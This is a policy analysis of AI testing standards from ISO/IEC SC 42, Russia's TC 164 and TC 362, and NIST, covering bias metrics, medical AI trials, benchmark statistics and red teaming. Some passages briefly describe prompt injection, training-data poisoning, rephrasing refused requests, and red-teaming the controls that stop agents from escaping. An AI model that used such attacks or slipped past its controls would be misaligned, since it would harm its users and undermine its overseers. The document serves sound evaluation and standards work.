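TS 42119-2 follows an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021, in defining bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others". This definition is neutral and includes differences needed for safety, such as when software gives children a smaller dose of medicine than adults. SC 42 calls the harmful kind "unwanted" bias, though somebody still has to decide which differences are unwanted. The term appears in the title of ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers treating such bias in classification and regression.

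The recall formula in TS 4213 gives one simple measure if the tester applies it to two groups and subtracts:

difference = TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

Suppose the hospital tests the software with 1,000 messages from native speakers, 100 of them urgent, and 1,000 from people still learning the language, 300 of them urgent. The software recognises 90 per cent of the urgent messages in each group and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the others as urgent.

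| Measure | Native speakers | Learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages recognised | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | None |
| Messages marked urgent | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 16 points |
| Marked messages that really are urgent | 90 of 180 (50%) | 270 of 340 (79%) | 29 points |

The software is unbiased by the first measure but very biased by the other two. The first seems right for a hospital, because patients with urgent problems have the same chance of getting help in either group. An employer or a bank might have good reasons, or a legal duty, to compare how often each group gets a positive decision.

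On bias, TS 4213 only recommends that training and test data be as free of sampling bias as possible, and that developers report what they did to find and reduce bias. It doesn't prescribe a measure of bias.

### The blanks that users fill in

For each of these properties, SC 42 has defined something to measure and left the required value to somebody else.

| Property | Document | What it settles | What the user decides |
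|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | TS 4213 | The formulas, and the separation of training and test data | Which score matters and how high it must be |
| Stability | 24029-2 | What a claim of stability has to state | The range of changes to the input |
| Robustness by sampling | Draft 24029-3 | The measures, and when to set a threshold | The disturbances, the number of test items and the threshold |
| Bias | Definition in TS 42119-2 | The meaning of the word | The groups, the measure and the largest acceptable difference |

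Under the four levels, the strongest of these count as test requirements without a pass mark. That is sensible for a method because, as with JTC 21's draft on risk management, no single pass mark would suit every use. SC 42's members would also have trouble agreeing on one.

The design works if someone with a reason to be strict sets the requirements that the standards leave open. The hospital could write into its contract that the software must recognise at least 95 per cent of urgent messages, measured under TS 4213 on 2,000 messages that the hospital supplies, and that spelling mistakes may lower this by no more than 3 percentage points. It would then have a pass mark without having to invent a test method. A regulator could do the same for every hospital in the country. When a national committee adopts an ISO text word for word, as Russia's TC 164 sometimes does, the national standard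 leaves the same requirements open.

If nobody else chooses the metric, test data and threshold, the developer does. A claim that a product "was tested to ISO/IEC standards" therefore means almost nothing unless it states all three. Developers who chose differently also can't compare their scores, and Singapore wants SC 42 to work on this problem for chatbots.

### Red teaming and Singapore's proposal

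SC 42 has two projects that deal with generative AI more directly, both at an early stage. The first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is about red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. It will apply to all types of AI and explain how to identify risks and ways to attack, plan and carry out the exercise, and report the findings. Its scope lists "guidance" and "recommendations" but no requirements, so a developer probably won't have to red-team anything to follow it. The project has been at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, since 15 April 2025.

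Part 8 covers systems that take written prompts and produce text. Two Singaporean government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, announced on 20 April that Singapore had proposed it as the first international standard for testing generative AI (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore that week, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. EnterpriseSG also leads Singapore's programme for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 and accrediting its certifiers, so Singapore evidently thinks that generative AI needs a separate test method as well as the management certificate.

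The proposed document would be a technical specification rather than a full standard. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists it at stage 20.00 as well, with a working group's first draft, and national bodies can still change it a great deal.

The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, describes current testing methods as fragmented and inconsistent. It lists risks including invented facts, toxic language, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. It would cover both benchmarks, which score a system's answers against criteria set in advance, and red teaming, in which testers change their approach as they learn what works. The red teaming is limited to attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data. The proposal also covers only text, so it excludes what an agent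 does with other software.

The proposal promises "consistent and reproducible" assessments with comparable results, but it rules out specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. Leaving these out makes results harder to compare. Suppose two laboratories test the same chatbot, which gives a harmful answer to any prompt in their collection 2 per cent of the time. The first laboratory tries each prompt once and reports a failure rate of about 2 per cent. The second tries each prompt five times and counts a failure if any answer is harmful. If the answers are independent, it reports 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. A buyer who saw only the two figures would think the second laboratory had tested a far worse chatbot.

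If both laboratories followed a good Part 8, they would document the number of attempts, the source of the prompts and the rule for judging answers, so the buyer could see why their figures differ. That would be a clear improvement, since developers now publish safety scores with very different amounts of detail. But the figures would be comparable only if the laboratories also used the same prompts, number of attempts, judging rule, and chatbot version and settings. A later standard or a regulator could set these details, as TC260 has partly done with its quotas and 1,000-question samples.

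Red teaming results are harder to compare than benchmark results, even when they are well documented. One tester may find a weakness in an hour that another misses in a week, so the number of successful attacks depends partly on the team. Two reports in the same format would let a reader compare how much time and access the teams had and what they tried, but wouldn't show that the system with fewer known weaknesses was safer.

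SC 42 is preparing a related technical report, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*. SC 42's members voted on the final draft between 22 December 2025 and 16 February 2026. Singapore intends its proposal to build on this report, but a technical report can't contain requirements, so any binding rule on how to run a benchmark would have to be in Part 8 itself or in a standard that Part 8 refers to.

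The best evidence for comparability would come from a pilot in which several laboratories test one frozen version of a chatbot by the same method. A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets similar results each time, and reproducible if different laboratories do. With 1,000 prompts and a true failure rate of 2 per cent, chance alone would put most results between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. If two laboratories differed by much more than a point, they would have to look for another cause, such as a different view of what counts as harmful. The proposal cites joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025 as examples of combining benchmarks with red teaming, but gives no figures on how closely the institutes' results agreed.

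## Russia's trust standards and tests by sector

SC 42's test methods let whoever uses them set the pass mark. Under Russia's medical AI standards, which contain TC 164's most detailed tests, the manufacturer usually sets it, and an accredited laboratory checks whether the product performs as described in the manufacturer's own documents. TC 164's general standards on trust and quality require less, and a tester can check compliance with the trust standard almost entirely by reading.

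### The catalogue

At the end of 2022 Russia had 68 standards documents on AI, including the 40 approved through TC 164, according to IIS. This is the latest full count, because IIS's later notices and Rosstandart's catalogue entries cover one document at a time. The total has grown every year since 2022. The table lists 23 documents by origin and sector. "PNST" is the prefix for a preliminary standard.

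| Kind | Documents | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General, written in Russia | GOST R 59276-2020, 59277-2020, 59898-2021 | Trust, classification of AI systems, quality |
| Based on ISO/IEC texts | GOST R 70462.1-2022, 71476-2024, 72514-2026, 72515-2026; PNST 836-2023, 842-2023 | Robustness, terms, impact assessment, transparency, functional safety, quality model |
| Medicine | GOST R 59921.0 to 59921.7, 71671-2024, 72484-2025 | Trials, datasets, changes, use in clinics, decision support, terms |
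| Education | GOST R 59897-2021, 59900-2021 | Data protection, test samples |
| Transport and toys | Two standards in force since June and September 2026 | Driver monitoring, AI toys |

None of the six documents based on ISO/IEC texts sets a test that a system must pass. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024) defines terms, and its *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022) surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its preliminary standard *ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023) describes risks and methods for AI in safety functions, such as stopping a machine when somebody comes too close. It follows a draft of the ISO/IEC report, not the published version. Another preliminary standard, *ПНСТ 842-2023* (2023), adopts the ISO/IEC quality model for AI. Both expire on 1 January 2027 unless Rosstandart extends or replaces them.

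The two newest borrowed standards took effect on 1 May 2026. GOST R 72514 gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on people and how to document the assessment. Its five annexes, all informative, include a list of possible harms and benefits and a template, according to IIS. The standard can help a company decide what to test, but it doesn't replace testing. For example, a company assessing a chatbot for teenagers could use the template to record emotional dependence as a possible harm, decide on safeguards and finish the assessment without measuring how the chatbot talks to lonely users.

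GOST R 72515 gives buyers, auditors and regulators a common vocabulary for information about a system's context, model and datasets. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026) describes it as a basis for later transparency standards for particular industries. Those standards would have to specify what a developer must disclose.

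### Checking trust on paper

GOST R 59276-2020 is TC 164's general standard on ways to ensure trust in AI systems. It bases trust on evidence that a system can do its tasks "with the required quality", which raises the question of who decides what that quality is.

The Moscow health department's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine has published methods that laboratories can use to test medical AI against seven standards, including this one (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2023, *Технические испытания систем искусственного интеллекта*). The methods are recommendations, and another laboratory could be stricter. But the centre knows the committee's intentions well, because it runs TC 164's healthcare subcommittee. Daria Sharova, the subcommittee's secretary in 2021, helped write the methods. One of her slides from that year includes the maxim that whoever develops the standards runs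 the market.

The method defines "testing" against GOST R 59276 as analysis of the documents that the customer submits. Apart from confirming that the product identifies itself correctly, for instance by version number, the tester reads. The documents have to cover six broad characteristics, which the method divides into 21:

- **Functionality:** suitability for the task, correctness, working with other systems, compliance with standards and laws, and protection against unauthorised access.
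- **Reliability:** how often the system fails, how well it copes with errors, and how it recovers.
- **Efficiency:** response time and use of resources.
- **Usability:** how easily people can understand, learn and operate the system.
- **Maintainability:** how easily engineers can diagnose faults, change the system and test it again, and the risk that a change has unexpected effects.
- **Portability:** how easily the system can move to a new environment or take the place of another product.

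The system conforms if the descriptions of these characteristics are present and complete. The method sets no minimum value for any of them, so a manufacturer that accurately documented daily crashes would still meet the requirement to provide information on failures.

The list comes from ISO/IEC 9126, a quality model for ordinary software that ISO first published in 1991 and later replaced. The list doesn't cover bias or inputs designed to fool a model. The newer ISO/IEC model in PNST 842 adds qualities such as robustness and transparency, but Russia has adopted it only as one of the preliminary standards due to expire in January.

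The tester also looks for information on each stage of the system's life, from the first statement of requirements to decommissioning. One item is construction and installation work, which would suit a factory control system better than a program that reads X-rays. The requirements for the physical conditions in which the tester reads the documents are more precise than any for the AI itself. The laboratory needs calibrated instruments for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and the room has to be between 15 and 35°C.

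This is a process requirement on the four-level scale. It has some value, because a company that must describe how its system recovers from a failure may notice that it has no recovery plan.

TC 164's general standard on quality, GOST R 59898-2021, is closer to a test. According to iot.ru, it sets requirements for a test programme and for the quality of development, and it has provisions on metrics and on forming a group of experts. The iot.ru summary lists no required scores. The standard covers uses as different as school software and tumour detection, so a single required score would be hard to set.

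The committee's chairman, Sergey Garbuk, has worked on the harder problem of getting a score that is valid where people will use a system. In a 2025 talk, he presented methods for getting "representative" estimates of quality under given operating conditions, with less work for certifiers (Russian Institute for Standardization, 2025). Members of the institute's scientific council noted that the results had gone into the standardisation programme for AI up to 2030.

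Developers who want an outside assessment against a general-purpose standard can apply for a voluntary certificate called Intellometrika. HSE (2024), the Moscow university that created the scheme, lists both GOST R 59276 and GOST R 59898 among the documents its rules are based on. Certification bodies under contract with HSE assess the product, and contracted laboratories test it. They can certify against a standard, the scheme's own documents or the terms of a contract, so two certificates can mean very different things. One might show that a system met a contract's requirement to find 95 per cent of defective welds, while another, for GOST R 59276, might rest on the kind of reading the Moscow centre describes.

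Under HSE's rules, the certificate cannot replace any compulsory check. But one of the scheme's aims is to gather evidence for future technical regulations on AI, which could make some of the scheme's tests compulsory.

### How a laboratory tests medical AI

In the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that includes Russia, AI software for a medical task is a medical device and needs a technical trial and a clinical trial before registration. The GOST R 59921 series covers both the trials and the product's later use. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59921.0-2022* (2022) sets out the series' general aims and terms, and other parts cover subjects such as datasets and systems that keep learning. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59921.7-2022* (2022) covers test methods for software that analyses medical images. The Moscow centre wrote this part too.

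Vasilev and colleagues give the example of a program for finding bleeding in CT scans of the brain. Its manufacturer applies to an accredited laboratory and encloses the manuals, the technical file and a draft test programme. The draft lists the characteristics that the manufacturer claims and wants to prove. The laboratory and the manufacturer then agree on the methods.

The manufacturer must then give the laboratory the dataset of scans from its own earlier validation. The test set must include both healthy and sick patients, cover every intended use and contain nothing from the training data. The laboratory may add difficult scans, such as noisy ones or ones from a faulty machine, to see how robust the program is. Without these additions, the laboratory would mostly be repeating a test whose result the manufacturer already knew.

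Laboratory staff then install the program and study its manuals. The manufacturer may train them if necessary, but they can't use special knowledge that isn't in the documentation. This rule is sensible because it puts them in the position of a hospital that has just bought the program. The staff measure how accurately and quickly the program reads the scans, and check whether it gives the same results when they repeat the test on the same computer. The method for the whole trial should also cover reproducibility on different computers.

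Finally, they compare the results with the standards and with the figures in the manufacturer's documents. A product that falls short gets a report marked non-compliant, which does not support its registration.

This procedure contains most of the six parts of a good test requirement, including an outside tester and a consequence. But the manufacturer sets the pass mark. If one company declares that its program finds 80 per cent of haemorrhages and another declares 95, a measured result of 90 passes the first program and fails the second. Hospitals can see the declared figures, which gives manufacturers a reason not to set them too low. This incentive works only if buyers compare the figures and companies measured them on similar patients.

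The methods for the individual standards in the series are less demanding than the overall trial:

| Standard | Subject | What testers check under the Moscow method |
|---|---|---|
| GOST R 59921.3-2021 | Systems that keep learning | Whether the manufacturer has a plan for managing changes and their risks |
| GOST R 59921.4-2021 | Performance in use | 14 items, 12 of them about information in the documents |
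| GOST R 59921.5-2022 | Datasets | Whether the description of the training data covers the patients, equipment, number of cases, confirmed diagnoses and labelling method |

The plan is especially important for GOST R 59921.3 because a system that learns from new patients may change after the laboratory has tested it. The tester checks that the plan describes how the manufacturer will keep each change safe, but doesn't have the system learn something new and then retest it.

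Under GOST R 59921.4, the two items that concern the system's actual behaviour are the type and format of its conclusions and its speed. The method for speed uses a simple ratio:

X = A / B

The formula divides A, the average number of decisions the system makes in a given time, by B, the number the manufacturer declared. According to a note under the formula, results of 1 or less are acceptable and the smallest is best. This is backwards. If the manufacturer declares 60 scans an hour, a program that processes 30 scores 0.5 and passes, while one that processes 90 scores 1.5 and fails. The note would make sense for the time per scan, where less is better, so somebody probably copied it from such a measure. A laboratory would presumably notice the mistake, but it affects one of the few numerical limits in the method.

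The method sets no minimum number of patients for datasets. Suppose a manufacturer declares a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that its program finds 90 of every 100 sick patients, but the true figure is 85. If the laboratory tests scans from 100 sick patients, the program will still reach 90 per cent about one time in ten. With 1,000 sick patients, it would almost never do so.

### Clinical trials and later monitoring

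*Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* reports that the developer usually writes the clinical trial plan together with an outside medical organisation. These trials are supposed to assess efficacy and safety, but the article observes that in practice they are external validation, in which the program is run on data not used to develop it. This can show that the program finds disease on unfamiliar scans, but not whether doctors make better decisions with its help or start missing things that it overlooks.

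One registered product, PhthisisBioMed, analyses chest X-rays. Its developers' article, *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, reports a clinical trial on 1,536 cases that found an average sensitivity of 97.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 96.6 to 98.4). At that rate, the program would miss about 25 of every 1,000 sick patients. That is impressive if it also clears most healthy people, but sensitivity doesn't measure this, so a program that marked every X-ray as abnormal would score 100 per cent.

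After registration, the manufacturer still has to find out whether the program works on new patients and equipment. *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* (Zinchenko and Arzamasov, 2022) gives developers a method for planning this clinical monitoring. SC 42's tests for concept drift address a similar need. For example, a hospital can change its X-ray machine without changing its software, and the scans may then look different from those in the trial.

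More medical standards have followed the original series. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71671-2024* (2024) covers the basics of decision support systems for doctors, and GOST R 72484-2025 sets out basic terms, according to www1.ru (2026). The Moscow centre is also working on a standard for ultrasound, which Vladzymyrskyy, Zinchenko and colleagues describe in *Разработка ГОСТ «Системы искусственного интеллекта в ультразвуковой диагностике»*. In education, Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 59900-2021* (2021) covers the samples used to test AI, and GOST R 59897-2021 covers collecting and protecting data, according to the Russian Institute for Standardization's catalogue.

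### Monitoring drivers

Since 15 June 2026 Russia has had a standard for AI that monitors drivers. The system has to track how often and how long a driver yawns, how the head tilts, and whether the face is tense or relaxed. It also has to analyse the pace and intonation of speech and recognise the sounds of yawns and sighs. It has to assess the driver's present state, predict short-term changes such as stress, falling attention or sleep, and pass the results to the car's active safety systems, according to www1.ru.

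These functions are much more specific than "trust", and each is testable. However, the published accounts don't mention a committee, a limit on missed cases or false alarms, or how far ahead the system must predict that a driver will fall asleep. A warning half a second beforehand would meet a requirement to "predict" but would do little to help a driver on a motorway.

A limit on false alarms would be just as important. If the system assesses the driver once a minute and wrongly detects drowsiness 1 per cent of the time, it raises nearly five false alarms in the 480 assessments of an eight-hour shift. A lorry driver would probably learn to ignore the alarms, and if the system's output affects the brakes or steering, a false alarm could itself be dangerous.

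Rosstandart expects experience with the standard to help it write the "final version of the national standard" (www1.ru, 2026). This suggests that the current version is preliminary, so the omission of numerical limits may be deliberate. Manufacturers could collect data on missed cases and false alarms for a few years, and the committee could then set limits based on real journeys.

The September standard for AI toys covers products for children aged 1 to 14 and includes requirements on safety, data and parental control, according to www1.ru's *AI in a Child's Hands* (2026). Rosstandart says the standard has no international counterpart.

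### Security belongs to another committee

Rosstandart and the Russian Institute for Standardization supervise TC 164, according to МГУ (2024). The Institute for System Programming's draft on secure AI development belongs to FSTEC's committee, TC 362. The two committees' work overlaps. TC 164's standard on medical images refers to the 2016 edition of GOST R 56939, a secure software standard, and the TC 362 draft adapts the 2024 edition. The draft, in turn, maps its processes onto the life-cycle stages in GOST R 71539-2024, Russia's standard on how organisations develop AI systems.

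The draft would be more useful to a security tester than GOST R 59276. It treats the model's weights and the software around them as separate things to protect. That software includes filters on the model's behaviour, links to databases and search engines, and AI agents. Developers would need security requirements for the model, defences against known attacks, and continuous monitoring once the model is in use. They would also have to simulate an attacker and check the model's quality, as Padaryan and colleagues explain.

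For training data, the draft requires a security analysis with software tools and "cross-annotation", which should let labellers catch each other's mistakes. For training, it requires a protected computing environment, trusted machine learning frameworks, and procedures and metrics for training quality. The slides include no maximum attack success rate and no minimum model score. Judging by the slides, the draft sets both process and test requirements but lets the developer choose the pass marks.

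Padaryan and colleagues recommend basing requirements on existing tools, and the institute's own testing platform shows what such requirements could cover. By May 2026 the platform had tests for altered inputs that fool a model, attacks that extract private data, and poisoned training data. It worked with images, video, tables and time series. Support for classifying text and a test for inputs unlike anything in the training data were still planned.

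Tying requirements to existing tools prevents rules that a developer can satisfy on paper, a weakness of China's requirement to search for backdoors. But if committees set requirements only once a tool exists, companies have little commercial reason to build tools for dangers that no rule covers yet. A committee could avoid this by first requiring developers to investigate a new danger and publish their method, then adding a pass mark once a reliable test exists.

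### Language models

Judging by their titles and subjects, none of the 23 documents in the catalogue table is specifically about large language models or general-purpose systems. This is weak evidence about the whole catalogue, which already had 68 documents in 2022. The general standards on trust and quality can apply to a chatbot, but their lists of characteristics give its developer little help in deciding what questions to test it with. The terminology in GOST R 71476 is based on an ISO/IEC text published a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

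TC 362's draft explicitly covers generative AI and lists controls on language model output among its tools. The Institute for System Programming has also built tests for language models with RANEPA, Russia's presidential academy of public administration. One of them, SLAVA, has about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography, with three levels of sensitivity. The questions come from school and university exams and from specialists at the two institutions. Padaryan and colleagues describe the official sources behind the questions as close to the Russian state's position.

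A high score on SLAVA therefore shows partly that a model knows the subjects and partly that it gives answers the state would accept. SLAVA resembles the political questions in China's standard, but it is a benchmark with no legal force. A larger system called GRACE-LLM includes SLAVA and can test more than 50 models with over 30 metrics. It also rewords questions in more than ten ways without changing their meaning, which helps to catch a model that has learned the expected answer to one wording. A standard could use the same technique for questions about weapons or dangerous medical advice, because a user who is refused can rephrase the request.

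## NIST's measurement guidance and government model testing

NIST has published far more than TC 164 has on how to test language models, all of it voluntary. Its staff write frameworks, statistical methods and draft practices, and its testing centre also evaluates models.

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define SI, and older documents can keep their titles. A new NIST report on "SI agents" is therefore about ordinary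 AI agents, although "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### The 2023 framework and its profile

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The framework groups 72 short statements of desirable outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the system's context and possible harms, "Measure" covers the evaluation of those harms, and "Manage" covers what the organisation does about them.

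Measure 2.6, on safety, is among the most demanding. It describes a system that the organisation regularly evaluates for safety risks. The system is "demonstrated to be safe", its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and it can fail safely when it meets something outside its knowledge. Measure 2.6 doesn't specify a test, a number of test cases or a maximum failure rate. The framework also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, much as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own criteria.

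The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions, which are more specific than the framework's outcomes. Action MS-2.7-007, for example, suggests red teaming to test how well a system resists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads. The list would help a company that had only thought about offensive answers. But the action doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be, or what success rate would be too high.

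NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the framework's online edition. Those deletions would change which harms the framework names but would not add a test for any of them. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

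### The newer documents

Since 2024, NIST's guidance has shifted from general outcomes towards methods of measurement. Its newer documents have several series numbers, partly because of the change from "AI" to "SI".

| Document | Subject | Most recent version |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, 30 January 2026 |
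| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark scores | Final, early 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring systems in use | Final, March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation | First draft, August 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems | First draft of the 2026 edition, 9 November 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring "uplift" | First draft, 24 November 2026 |

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, covers how developers can identify, measure and reduce the risk that people misuse their models. According to NIST, the draft followed comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to measure what a model can do.

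NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The most direct way to measure it is to give people a hard task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Suppose 12 of 30 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the model may have made no difference. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 150 people in each group. Requiring such a study for every new model would be expensive, and small studies could easily miss a real danger.

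AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, may continue separately from the uplift document, because NIST presents the latter as an initial draft with a narrower subject. Its number leaves some doubt, since NIST renumbered the report on attacks from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and the uplift draft might similarly replace AI 800-1.

AI 200-2 helps an organisation build its own evaluation, called a "TEVV-Athlon" after testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The system goes through a series of events chosen to fit the organisation's aims. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The NIST draft also discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, concludes that companies shouldn't aim to show that a system has "passed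 TEVV". That is sensible advice for a company that wants to understand its system, but it is less helpful to a customer deciding whether to reject one.

Methods for monitoring AI systems already in use are even less developed. AI 800-4 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for this monitoring as "nascent".

### How to run a benchmark

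AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that software can run and score, for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the draft's practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are meant mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI.

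An insurance company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies would first state the claim it wants to be able to make, such as "the chatbot correctly answers at least 90 per cent of the questions our customers ask about home insurance". An evaluator can measure that, but "the chatbot is good at insurance" is too vague to test.

The company then needs a benchmark that fits the claim. A sample of real customer questions, with answers checked by claims staff, would fit better than a public set of exam questions for insurance brokers, because customers don't write like examiners and many leave out the fact on which the answer depends. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, recommends that designers define what they want to measure and then justify their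 claim that the test measures it.

The evaluator then has to fix the exact version of the model, the instructions it receives, the documents and tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and its time limit. Any of these can change the score. If the chatbot can search the policy documents during the test but not on the company's website, its score will be too high. The evaluator should also read a sample of the answers, because a broken search tool can make a capable model score badly.

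Published results often omit such details. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in one pass, so the averages are rough, but the finding about cost doesn't depend much on the scorer's judgement.

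Another common problem is contamination, where the test questions were in a model's training data and the model may have memorized the answers. The insurance company could check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. A score of 92 per cent on the public questions and 81 on the new ones would suggest that much of the difference came from memorization, as long as the new questions are no harder.

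A safer approach is to keep the questions secret. NIST is trying this in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which uses data that developers haven't seen, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair.

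Testing agents requires additional care. International guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government testing bodies, mostly does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, for topics such as the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works during a test. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton raised the issue of agents' reliability. An average score can hide unreliability. An agent that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time, which matters for a task such as paying suppliers.

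### How uncertain is a score of 80 per cent?

A model might take a 200-question benchmark ten times, always getting 150 questions right and 30 wrong, and getting the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 80 per cent, but the margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Margin after one run | Margin after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 80% on these 200 questions | ±2.2 points | ±0.7 points |
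| The model scores 80% on questions of this kind | ±5.5 points | ±5.1 points |

Both rows use 95 per cent confidence intervals. For the narrower claim, the only uncertainty comes from the 20 questions that the model answers inconsistently, and repeating the test soon removes most of it. The broader claim treats the 200 questions as a sample from a much larger set. Repeating the same questions barely reduces that uncertainty, because a different 200 might have been easier or harder, so the evaluator would need more questions.

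The calculation for the second row is

margin = 1.96 × √((B + W / r) / n)

where n is the number of questions, r the number of runs, B the variation in difficulty between questions (0.135 here) and W the variation between repeated answers to the same question (0.025). With one run, B and W add up to 0.16, which gives 5.5 points. Increasing r shrinks only W.

A good report would read something like "80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 to 85, for questions of this kind, over ten runs". A competing model that scores 83 per cent on the same benchmark might not be better. To find out, the evaluator should compare the two models question by question, which removes some of the uncertainty because both answered the same easy and hard questions.

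AI 800-3 makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. The two can differ and need separate calculations, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies. NIST recommends a family of statistical models called generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. In NIST's tests on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, this method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benefit depends on choosing a statistical model that fits the data, so this method also requires some expertise.

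The insurance company still has to decide whether 80 per cent is good enough. If it claimed 90 per cent, an interval of 75 to 85 per cent shows that the chatbot falls short of that claim, but the company chose the 90 per cent figure itself.

### Drafts offered to standards bodies

Some of NIST's work could become part of a formal standard. In its "zero drafts" project, launched in March 2025, NIST writes an unusually complete first draft with public input and then submits it to a private standards organisation as a proposal. The organisation's members can still change the draft, and NIST expects they probably will.

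The pilot covers two topics. The first is documentation of models and datasets, for which NIST has published a full draft that lists fields that "should or could" appear. The second is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which was still at the outline stage in August 2026. NIST intends the testing draft to fit with ISO/IEC standards and has chosen an American committee that could develop it further.

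The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported NIST's process. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods but argued that evaluation is broader than the four activities in the draft's title. Both organizations represent or serve companies that a stricter standard would bind.

CAISI's work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to help industry write standards and open protocols so that agents from different companies can work together securely, "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about agent identity, which matters because a bank, for example, needs to know whose agent is asking to move money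 and what it may do. Neither request set a test for agents. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influenced procurement and supervision.

In October 2026, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends testing and red-teaming the controls on an agent, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. The recommendation doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what share of escapes the controls have to stop.

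### Tests that the government runs itself

Besides writing guidance on testing, CAISI tests models itself. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies joined voluntarily. No NIST standard requires a developer to sign such an agreement or specifies a test result that would block a release.

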